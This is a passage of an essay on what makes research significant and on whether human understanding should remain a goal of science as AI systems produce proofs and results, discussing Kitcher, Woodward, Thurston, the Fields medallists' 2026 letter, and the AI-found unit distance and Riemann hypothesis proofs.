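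Mohammadian argues that Laudan's account is really about theoretical virtues. A theory gains scope or accuracy when it solves an empirical problem, and consistency when it removes a contradiction. Laudan himself later described the aims of science in these terms, as did Thomas Kuhn, who had first described ordinary science as puzzle-solving. Carl Hempel suggested to Kuhn that accuracy and scope are goals in themselves, not just means of solving puzzles, and Kuhn agreed that this was an improvement.

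Mohammadian himself thinks that theorizing aims at the best balance of such virtues, but he argues that people who think science aims at truth have to look for theories with these virtues too. Some of them believe what a theory says about an unobservable thing only after experimenters have detected the properties it describes. For electrons, the scanning electron microscope provides very good evidence of this kind, because it steers a beam of them across a specimen and detects the signals that come back. But engineers could build it only with a theory of electrons that was consistent, accurate at the scale of nanometers, broad enough to cover the beam, the lenses and the specimen, and compatible with the theories behind the other components.

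This is a good argument that scientists need the virtues to find out what is true about things they cannot see. It does much less to show which subjects deserve a theory. Magnus imagines a careful research program to count the letter "e" in a university library. The resulting theory could be accurate, simple and consistent. A defender of the virtues would presumably say that it lacks scope, but judging scope requires measuring the size of a subject, which raises the problem of counting truths again.

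The virtues also depend partly on people. Mohammadian includes some that matter because they help people understand. He also cites Samir Okasha's argument that no unique algorithm can choose between theories by how they rank on each virtue.

### Is curiosity a good enough foundation?

Brown thinks that natural curiosity is too weak to support Kitcher's account. Kitcher rejected the search for laws because nobody could say why finding them was valuable, but a skeptic can ask the same thing about the questions that people are naturally curious about. If Kitcher can reply that people who don't see the point are dull, defenders of laws can too. This objection seems less damaging than Brown suggests, because a philosopher who defends laws by saying that people with a healthy curiosity want to know them has accepted that the significance of laws depends on people.

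Brown's point about variation is harder to answer. Salvador Luria, a Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist, admitted that he lacked enthusiasm for the "big problems" of the universe and the early Earth. If even scientists disagree about which questions are interesting, Kitcher has to either downgrade the questions that only physicists care about or let physicists judge how important those questions are. Brown also expects practical needs to outweigh mild curiosity almost every time.

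Kitcher relies on the fact that people tolerate different interests but still find it odd when somebody obsesses over trifles or is curious about nothing. These reactions are enough to exclude counting letters in a library, but probably not to rank astronomy against microbiology. Magnus accepts that curiosity is a real source of significance but doubts that it is stable, since a student's curiosity can depend on whether the class meets before or after lunch. How much people agree about what is interesting is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure this agreement among mathematicians.

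Brown would start instead from the pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, who held that inquiry begins when something interrupts an activity. A physician who prescribes the usual antibiotic and finds that it doesn't work has a genuine problem. A problem's significance depends on how important the activity is and how badly the problem disrupts it. A slight doubt about the side effects of vaccines can therefore matter a great deal, and so can a fundamental difficulty in a branch of physics that few people value.

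Brown argues that connections in a graph are neither sufficient nor necessary for significance. Descartes's evil demon, who deceives people about everything, would affect every science if it existed, but no scientist needs to investigate it. Chaos theory and mathematical logic, by contrast, attracted intense interest when they still had few connections to other research.

This is a useful warning for anyone designing a system to generate many research questions. Peirce complained that phrasing a sentence as a question does not create a real doubt, and a language model can phrase sentences as questions indefinitely. But Brown's account also requires information about people, because somebody has to judge which activities matter, and Brown says only that they come to matter through a complex history.

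### Do present interests hold back future science?

Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas received little recognition until years after his death. A nineteenth-century community that ranked research by its own interests would not have chosen them, though they turned out to be very important. Simon uses cases like this to argue that Kitcher's approach would stifle science.

Kitcher concedes in *Organizing Inquiry* that any measure of epistemic value will embody current ideas about what is significant, and that people may judge significance very differently after a discovery is made. He also grants that if research had to conform to a society's actual values, it might never include the studies that would expose that society's prejudices. His partial remedy is to rely on the interests people would have after learning about the options and listening to one another, which is the basis of his ideal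 of well-ordered science.

The physicist David Goodstein, who reviewed Kitcher's book for *American Scientist*, prefers instead to rely on the existing system. He argues that nobody knows in advance what research will find, but that some scientists have an instinct for the most important questions, and the system tends to find and fund those scientists.

Mendel's case is weaker evidence against Kitcher than it appears. Biologists of the time already cared about heredity but didn't see that crossing peas would help explain it, so the graph they would have drawn lacked an arrow connecting the two. Someone who believed that significance lies in the laws of nature would have overlooked Mendel for the same reason. People can also make the opposite mistake, as Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle did when they thought alchemy was important.

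Any system that ranks questions in advance should reserve some effort for those that rank low. Magnus suggests that a community that knows how often research brings surprises would choose to fund some long shots. He adds that the community cannot tell from this knowledge which ones to pick.

### Truths that matter whoever asks

Suppose an asteroid is heading for a town whose inhabitants have never thought about asteroids. Its path matters to them, even though nobody has asked about it. Kitcher's account can allow for this, because people's interests go beyond the questions they ask. The inhabitants want to stay alive, and the asteroid's path affects whether they will.

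A harder case is a deep truth about the structure of the universe that would meet no practical need and make nobody curious, even after they heard of it. Bishop and Trout would presumably say that it is still worth knowing. Magnus objects that they give no argument for this, but Kitcher has no proof that they are wrong. The disagreement may not matter much for a system that has to divide a budget, because even if such a truth has value in itself, nobody can measure that value and compare it with the value of a cancer treatment.

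### What a machine would need to know

If significance were objective, a research system could look for it in the subject matter. It could search for laws that apply in many fields, kinds that support many predictions, and contradictions between theories, without considering what anyone wanted.

On Kitcher's view those searches are still useful, because they help to establish which questions bear on which others. That is a matter of fact, and a system that has read far more of the literature than any specialist may well judge it better than people do. But people have to supply the points at the start of the arrows, such as the 10 for development and the 10 for cancer, because those are not facts about cells.

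Once people have fixed a goal, a system can do a lot by calculation. Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and have two methods, one likely to work and one risky. Given each method's chance of success, one can calculate how many chemists should try each. He doubts that anyone can do the same for science as a whole, because there is no fixed quantity to maximize.

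Magnus likewise concludes that Kitcher's ideal cannot determine exactly how much to spend on space exploration compared with particle physics. It can still show that something is wrong when medical research on rare, mild complaints crowds out research on common, severe illnesses. A system with rough information about people's interests might therefore be better at rejecting bad research agendas than at finding the best one.

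A system might also try to predict people's interests instead of asking about them. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that an AI should not choose the questions even if it knew human values perfectly, because a community partly forms its values by deliberating about them. Similarly, a perfect prediction of an election would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who take part. They welcome AI that combines people's preferences and proposes research agendas, and they would let it make many routine choices, provided that people set the standards and can reject what it proposes.

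The comparison with elections is persuasive for research that uses public money or puts other people at risk. It is much less persuasive when one person runs a system on a laptop to satisfy their own curiosity. In that case, the system may only need to predict accurately what that person would find interesting.

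## Explanation and understanding as goals

People who find a fact interesting often want to know why it is so. Doctors used aspirin for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. It was already true that aspirin relieves pain, so his explanation must have added something to that truth. If a research system ought to look for explanations as well as truths, its designers need to know what an explanation adds, and whether that still matters when no person understands it.

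### What an explanation adds

One answer is unification. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives people understanding by reducing the number of facts they have to accept without explanation. Kitcher developed the idea in 1981 by counting patterns of argument instead of facts, although he later doubted that unifying the sciences was the aim of research. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, together with rules about what can fill them. Natural selection provides a simple one:

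1. Members of a population differ in ___, and offspring inherit the difference.
2. In this environment, members with ___ leave more offspring.
3. So ___ becomes more common.

The blank could be dark wings in moths that rest on sooty trees, penicillin resistance in bacteria, or deep beaks in finches during a drought that leaves only hard seeds. Three seemingly unrelated facts now follow from one pattern. On Kitcher's account, the best explanations are those that yield the most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

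A program could be programmed to derive as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, but it would soon arrive at the trivial pattern "God wants ___, so ___", which yields every fact. Kitcher excluded this pattern by also requiring patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. "God wants ___, so ___" accepts any sentence, true or false. However, he did not give a general formula for weighing stringency against the number of patterns, and a program would need one.

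James Woodward gave a different answer in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For him, an explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", because it tells them how the outcome would change if someone intervened on its causes. Take the formula for the time a pendulum needs to swing out and back:

T = 2π√(L/g)

A pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back, is about 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. A one-meter pendulum has a period of about 2 seconds. If it were four meters long, its period would be about 4 seconds, and on the Moon the one-meter pendulum's period would be about 4.9 seconds. A table of a thousand careful timings of one pendulum in one laboratory would be accurate, but it would not let us predict how the period changes with length or gravity.

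The formula also lets someone calculate the length from the swing time, yet nobody thinks the swing time explains the length. On Woodward's account, this is because changing the length changes the swing time, but changing the swing time by taking the pendulum to the Moon doesn't change the length.

Designers can test this kind of explanation more easily than unification, since an experiment or simulation can often check the answer to a what-if question. But there are endless what-if questions about anything. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) note that people's values and interests can change which causal dependencies matter for understanding. A system could explain in detail why one grain of sand came to rest where it did, so designers who ask for explanations still need an account of what makes one significant.

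### Progress as knowledge or as understanding

Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, not just true beliefs. For example, a community that forms its beliefs by astrology might get a run of them right by luck. It would have more true beliefs than before but no good grounds for them, and Bird denied that this would be scientific progress.

Finnur Dellsén replied in 2016 that progress consists in increased understanding, by which he means that science progresses precisely when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. His best case is Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny particles in a liquid, as the result of collisions with molecules. Some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and Jean Perrin's decisive experiments were a few years away, so Einstein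 arguably did not yet know that his explanation was right. Dellsén counts it as progress anyway, while on Bird's view the progress came later, with the evidence.

This disagreement matters in practice for automated research, because a machine could fill an archive with correct findings that nobody can explain. Heidari and Mohseni, who side with Dellsén, observe that on Bird's account each of those findings is progress. On their own account, a finding is only potential progress until somebody can explain it, criticize it and build on it. Neither account helps much in ranking topics, however, because someone who measured more grains of sand would know more about the beach and could also predict more aspects of it.

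Two other philosophers connect understanding with human abilities. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory they have the skill to use. One sign of this skill is seeing roughly what the theory implies without calculating. For example, someone who pictures a gas as many moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Angela Potochnik argues that the world is too complicated for human minds to take in whole, so scientists use idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods such as frictionless surfaces and infinitely large populations. Idealizations make a model less true but can reveal a pattern that a full description would obscure.

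If Potochnik is right, a designer cannot maximize truth first and then add understanding, because the two sometimes conflict. Understanding also depends on the audience. An explanation could answer every what-if question correctly and still help nobody if it took a thousand years to read.

### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

AlphaFold 2 shows that a system can predict well without explaining. Thais and colleagues grant that its predictions are valuable knowledge but argue that it does not show why proteins fold as they do. They quote the scientist Ellen Zhong, who calls it a black box that gives the folded states "but not actually how you get there". Its designers had set aside the folding process to concentrate on the final shape.

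Dellsén's definition complicates the case because it includes prediction as well as explanation. Biologists can predict many more protein structures than they could before. But a biologist who submits a sequence and reads off the shape has learned to operate a tool, which is grasping how to predict something only in a thin sense. It may be fairer to say that AlphaFold increased understanding in the many fields that use protein structures but did much less for the theory of folding itself.

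Researchers have looked for that theory inside AlphaFold 2 and similar programs, with mixed results. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the folding pathways generated by AlphaFold 2 and other structure predictors with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The pathways contained some information about folding, but they predicted it less well than a trivial classifier that used features such as chain length. In the same year James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold 2 could assess the quality of candidate structures even without the evolutionary data it normally relies on. They took this as evidence that it had learned an approximation to the physical energy of a protein. These findings are compatible, because a program can learn which shapes are stable without learning how a protein reaches them.

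Work in physics suggests that people can sometimes learn more from a predictive model than its predictions. Thais and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fear and colleagues, which found that models trained on physical simulations had developed internal representations that matched concepts physicists use. By manipulating those representations, the researchers could add or remove a specific physical feature in a simulation. This is close to asking Woodward's what-if questions about the model's own workings.

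### Five norms for scientific AI

Thais and colleagues propose a field of research called scientific alignment, which would make AI systems serve the goals of science rather than whatever proxy is easiest to measure. They confine the argument to fundamental science. One example they warn about is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals. It optimized for theoretical stability, and materials scientists complained that many of the crystals were impossible to make or had no evident use.

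The technical half of the proposal consists of five norms. Imagine a system that reports that a certain drug lowers blood pressure:

- **Traceability.** A reader can follow the reasoning from the claim back to the trial data and to earlier knowledge.
- **Coherence.** The claim fits what scientists already accept about the drug, or the report points out the conflict.
- **Verifiability.** Other people can check the claim. Here they would repeat the trial, but astronomers cannot rerun a supernova and look instead for independent lines of evidence that agree.
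- **Calibration.** The stated uncertainty is accurate and carries through every stage of the analysis. If the estimated drop is 5 points, give or take 6, the system cannot say with confidence that the drug works.
- **Intelligibility.** Scientists can find out which factors produced the result, how it would change with different patients, and where it stops applying.

The paper also suggests ways to train models to follow these norms. Developers could write them into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own output. They could also use process reward models, which reward each step of an argument instead of only the final answer, so that a correct prediction reached through a spurious correlation would score badly. Scoring steps is harder here than in mathematics or coding, where a program can often check them, because judging whether a causal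 inference is sound usually takes an expert. The other half of the proposal concerns institutions such as peer review and the training of young scientists.

The five norms are a sensible checklist, and most of them would improve any research system. But they can conflict, so they don't yet amount to an objective. The most accurate model of a disease may be the least intelligible one, and the paper lists how to handle such conflicts as an open question. Only the fifth norm directly requires understanding. A system could do well on the other four with results that are well documented, reproducible and properly hedged but that its readers don't understand.

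The paper also sets aside the possibility that an AI's understanding could substitute for human understanding, on the grounds that there is no scientific evidence such systems are imminent. That assessment dates from March 2026, and an argument about the purpose of research should hold even if such systems are developed.

### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni suppose that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less wasted effort, and ask what reason people would then have to keep doing research. They answer that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". It is collective because no individual grasps all of science, and durable because each generation has to pass it on to the next.

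They derive a test with two parts. The first is that people should hand a research task to AI only if scientists as a community can still make sense of the results, defend them and argue against them without its help, and will not lose the skills this takes. The second part reserves judgments about which questions matter, and what findings mean for human purposes, for accountable humans. Understanding in the first part has three dimensions:

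- Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, the methods behind it and its limits.
- Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it.
- Capability retention means that the community can go on doing such work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

The uses of AI that the test permits depend on which part of a method produces the understanding. In a systematic review of well-organized literature, understanding comes mainly from the synthesis, so AI can search for and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people under study is the method, so having an AI take it over would change the research. Beginners should do more of the work themselves than experts. In one experiment that the paper cites, AI assistance impaired people's later understanding of a programming library they were learning,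 without saving them much time.

Nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a result before asking an AI, so the paper avoids rules that depend on knowing this. It relies instead on examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where researchers must defend their work without help. This is practical because people will not obey a rule against using a better tool in private.

Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish two kinds of finding. A finding is *verified* if someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is *understood* if, in addition, members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. As AI produces results faster than people can absorb them, the share of verified findings that anyone understands will fall. The paper proposes four rules for managing the gap:

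1. A paper that reports an AI-found result says whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
3. Funders and institutions treat the work of turning verified findings into understood ones as research in its own right.
4. That work begins with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people decide to pursue.

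The fourth rule is the closest to being usable by a machine. A system that tracks which results depend on which others could rank the missing explanations by how much damage an unnoticed error would do.

### The cost in lives

The most serious objection to making human understanding a goal is that understanding takes time, and people die in the meantime. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and leaving the research entirely to AI would bring a cure two years sooner. Insisting that humans follow the work would then lead to 200,000 more deaths.

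Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework does not restrict which treatments people may use. If an AI-found drug passes clinical trials, doctors can prescribe it immediately while researchers work on why it helps. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni add that using something nobody understands has its own drawbacks, because people are less able to foresee and correct its consequences.

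This answers the objection for finished treatments, but the delay can also arise earlier. The drug may reach its trial later if researchers must understand a method before adopting it and work out for themselves what the results mean. As the paper admits, explaining results that already work also uses money that could have paid for new results.

It therefore provides an urgent-need track, which lets AI do research without people keeping up. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must approve the exception democratically, researchers must disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. It is hard to say what counts as exceptional. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If cancer research qualifies, the exception covers a large part of medicine, but making that research wait would lead to more deaths. The case for making research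 wait for human understanding is much more convincing in cosmology or pure mathematics, where a delay seldom kills anyone.

### Could AI be the one that understands?

If the goal is for the community to understand, AI systems that explain and criticize scientific claims might count as members. Heidari and Mohseni reply that these systems' understanding would still not be *human* understanding, which is the aim their paper defends. This is true, but partly by definition, and the objection is that the definition is too narrow.

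The paper's further reasons are stronger. A society that relies on AI needs some check on whether the systems are reliable and pursue the right ends, and that check is of little use if it depends entirely on the same systems. The paper grants that this reason would weaken if researchers solved the alignment problem and could verify the solution. The other two reasons would remain: that understanding is an achievement with value in itself, and that people cannot govern themselves if they cannot follow, and so cannot contest, the reasons for what happens to them.

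Neither argument fully settles the matter. If understanding is valuable as an achievement, it is still unclear why an AI's achievement would have no value. Self-government gives people a good reason to understand vaccines, power grids and AI systems, but a nation can govern itself well without understanding number theory. The disagreement may also matter less in practice, because an AI that understood a result well enough to teach it would give people that understanding too. The troubling case is an AI with knowledge that it cannot teach, or that people no longer have the skills to learn.

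Two related objections are that scientists have always trusted experts in other fields and have always lost skills, as when software took over calculations that people once did by hand. The paper replies that the understanding usually passed to another human, whom people could question. Mathematics came close to an exception in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map. The computer checked more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because humans had designed its strategy and understood the program, but an AI may write a proof whose strategy no human has understood.

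### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good place to test how much understanding matters, because truth is less often in dispute there. Even in simple sums, proving a result is different from explaining it. A computer can reliably add the numbers from 1 to 100 and get 5,050 without showing why that is the total. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on does show why, because it gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The same method gives the total for the numbers from 1 to 200, which is 100 pairs of 201, or 20,100.

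A proof in the language Lean is the equivalent, for longer arguments, of the computer's sum. A small, trusted program checks every step, which leaves little room for error in the proof itself. But *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) emphasizes that somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

A correct Lean proof may also have little to do with the argument people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, three researchers later showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof did not correspond to the written one. A reader who studied the written proof would not learn the argument the computer had checked.

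The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that job. He thought people were uneasy about the proof of the four-color theorem because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted that the theorem was true.

Thurston also recalled that as a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, partly because they believed he was finishing it. He had given them results without enough of the thinking behind them. Later, in another area, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and the subject grew. One case proves little, but it shows that a human mathematician could drive others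 out of a field by proving correct theorems quickly.

His view is now close to official. An essay in Boston Review reports that in one year, nine out of ten federal grant proposals from its author's mathematics department used the word "understand" in their abstracts. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which came out of a workshop in the Netherlands, sets norms for AI in mathematics. Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. The International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing officially supports the declaration, according to the University of Edinburgh. Its guidelines include following the principles of open science and affirming "the humanity of authorship" (quoted by De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*).

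### The Fields medallists and their critics

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, issued a sharper statement, which Terence Tao, one of the 25, published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). An AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week earlier, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026).

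The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The declaration warns that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

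This is Goodhart's law applied to theorems. Proofs were a good proxy for understanding as long as people could rarely find one without understanding a good deal. Tao made the same point in a talk that the Simons Foundation reported in *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He said mathematicians used to let results speak for themselves, which worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

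Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who value understanding mainly as a means of solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means of understanding. He worries that the letter implies that the first group, in which he seems to include himself, has the wrong temperament. He had also declined to sign the Leiden Declaration, although he attended the workshop behind it.

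His objection matters to anyone writing an objective for a machine, because making "understanding" the only goal would overrule people who sincerely want something else. It is less clear whether those people want what a machine can give them. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered for himself what happens when one repeatedly takes differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better as a result. Handing him the proof would have settled the problem but deprived him of the afternoon's work that made it worthwhile.

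Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more dismissive in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and compares the famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but is now done by satellite.

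Nguyen is right that mathematicians' understanding was never complete. His comparison with longitude works less well, because a sailor only needs to know where the ship is. If people had navigated in order to learn about the stars, satellites would have replaced finding the ship's position, the part they cared about least. His argument succeeds for theorems people want to use but mostly fails for those they want to understand.

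In the same publication, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames the profession for its incentives. He argues that universities spent decades counting papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that mathematicians should instead get academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they do for proving an open problem. This would reward understanding more directly, but explanations would still be a proxy for it, and AI systems may soon write persuasive ones as readily as they write proofs.

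### Digesting the unit distance proof

One AI proof shows what this kind of digestion involves. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1. Erdős saw that it has more neighbors at some longer distances. For example, it has 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and 16 at distance √65. Shrinking the grid then makes the chosen distance 1. With larger grids the number of neighbors keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

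In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a shorter version of its argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Treat each grid point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Replace these numbers with a richer number system in which every number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one.
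2. Find many numbers in the system that have size 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to any point moves it exactly one unit in each coordinate.
3. Collect the system's numbers within a bounded region, and keep just one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points on the plane, and two points that differed by one of the special numbers are still one unit apart.
4. Let *f* grow. The number of points is at most C^*f* for some constant C, and each has on average at least c^*f* neighbors, where c is greater than 1. Both grow exponentially, so the number of neighbors is at least a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős's grid could not achieve.

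The original proof was valid, but the nine mathematicians improved it. They concentrated the new ideas in two short lemmas. The model had used many primes to build its special numbers, and Will Sawin saw that one prime is enough if it appears to a high enough power. The group also traced the main ingredients to earlier work in number theory and found that one of the model's steps was "unnecessarily subtle", because a stronger result was already in print. Their version also quantifies the improvement, showing that the number of pairs is at least *n* to the power of 1 + ε, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

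Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, asks in his contribution whether anyone learned something new about the problem from the proof. He gives a qualified yes, because the proof showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it did not introduce the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He also explains why humans had missed it. Finding it required someone to spend serious time trying to disprove what Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalize the old grid, and know the relevant number theory well.

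Gowers, in the same collection, describes an idea from his research group for measuring how hard a proof is. Imagine the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is something like

2^*k* + *t*

The term 2^*k* is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible series of *k* hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later hint, suggested by Sawin, is to try a sequence of number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short. He offers this as a measure of difficulty, but the hints are also much of what a reader would want from an explanation, and a system could be asked to supply them with its proof.

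Other researchers have begun to do similar work. *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its writers delayed publication to turn AI-found proofs, which had gaps and were "overly technical", into what they call digested mathematics. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October for new lemmas and constructions that people could use elsewhere, on the principle that a proof also provides methods. AI proofs may be hard to understand partly because their style differs from that of human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI-written proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with human ones. Measured by which earlier results they used, proofs from different AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human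 proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and came with no human-readable paper. Torres reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it the next day.

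Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version of the proof ran to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had first said more than 250,000 but later called that figure a joke. By the norms of Thais and colleagues, the proof does extremely well on traceability and verifiability, since it includes every step and anyone with enough computing power can check it, but it does about as badly as possible on intelligibility.

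Digestion began at once. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, tracked the size of the proof:

| Date in November 2026 | Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Original | 17,507,967 |
| 26 | Original after volunteers' cuts | 13,737,791 |
| 25 | Readable edition, made at Anthropic with Claude | 477,927 |
| 27 | Readable edition after further edits | 480,238 |

The big reduction thus came from an AI-assisted rewrite rather than from thousands of small edits. After the rewrite, contributors merged more than 2,000 changes without making the proof any shorter. Dehaye, who once worked on related mathematics, says the new edition is still not a proof he would find elegant. A program can measure line count, but a system that minimized it as a proxy for clarity might well produce a dense proof that is no easier to follow.

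Other people worked on the ideas in the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. First, number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes, throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. Second, a zero too far to one side of the critical line would have an effect on these sums that the bound rules out. Third, a symmetry of the zeta function excludes zeros on the other side. In Cambridge, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to a packed lecture theater, according to Plus Maths in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

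A map like this gives an expert some comprehension, in Heidari and Mohseni's sense, but not yet the ability to rebuild the hard estimate at its center or use its methods elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede think that proofs have to be intelligible and shareable to serve their purpose, which is to let people see for themselves that a theorem is true. It seems better to call the Lean file "verified but not yet understood" than to deny that it is a proof, since it establishes the theorem as firmly as anything could.

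The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the money for now. The institute holds that a formal check is not enough under its rules, and that mathematicians also have to understand the proof.

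## Who decides what matters to society

Some people want to understand the prime numbers and others want a cure for malaria, and money spent on one is not available for the other. If the importance of research depends on people's interests, as Kitcher argues, someone has to collect those interests and turn them into priorities. There are at least five ways to do it:

| Procedure | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
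|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governing science | Published results and scientists' opinions of one another's work | Each scientist, for their own work | A division of effort that nobody planned |
| Criteria for comparing fields | Grades for each field's prospects, people and usefulness | Officials, with advice from scientists in and around the field | Budgets for large fields |
| Markets | What buyers can pay | Companies and investors | Research whose results companies can sell |
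| Public and charitable funding | Applications and the funder's own mission | Officials, donors and expert panels | Grants |
| Well-ordered science | Informed preferences and estimates of success | Representatives of everyone affected | A research agenda for society |

### Scientists who govern themselves

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argues that nobody should set priorities for science as a whole. He compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team has to finish as fast as possible. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of their pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the team can do no better than that person could alone. The fastest method is to work in sight of one another, so that whenever one helper fits a piece, the others can look for the next step. Scientists do this by reading each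 other's publications and picking problems that suit their own abilities.

Scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to theory and the interest of the subject. No one is competent to compare astronomy with medicine directly, but astronomers can judge some physics, physicists can judge some chemistry, and so on. Polanyi argued that these overlaps create a common standard across science, and that funders should follow this standard by moving money from fields where it produces little of merit to fields where it would produce more.

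Polanyi called the aim of steering science toward public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on BBC radio. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi also describes how the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, tried to list neglected subjects for universities to take up. The lists were vague, and universities seem to have ignored them.

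The radio story is good evidence that experts cannot foresee what a basic theory will be used for. It is much weaker evidence against directed research, because the bomb came out of a huge government project with a fixed goal. Polanyi says he is leaving out work in industrial and government laboratories. His jigsaw analogy also assumes that all the helpers want to complete the same picture, whereas taxpayers and scientists may disagree about which research to fund.

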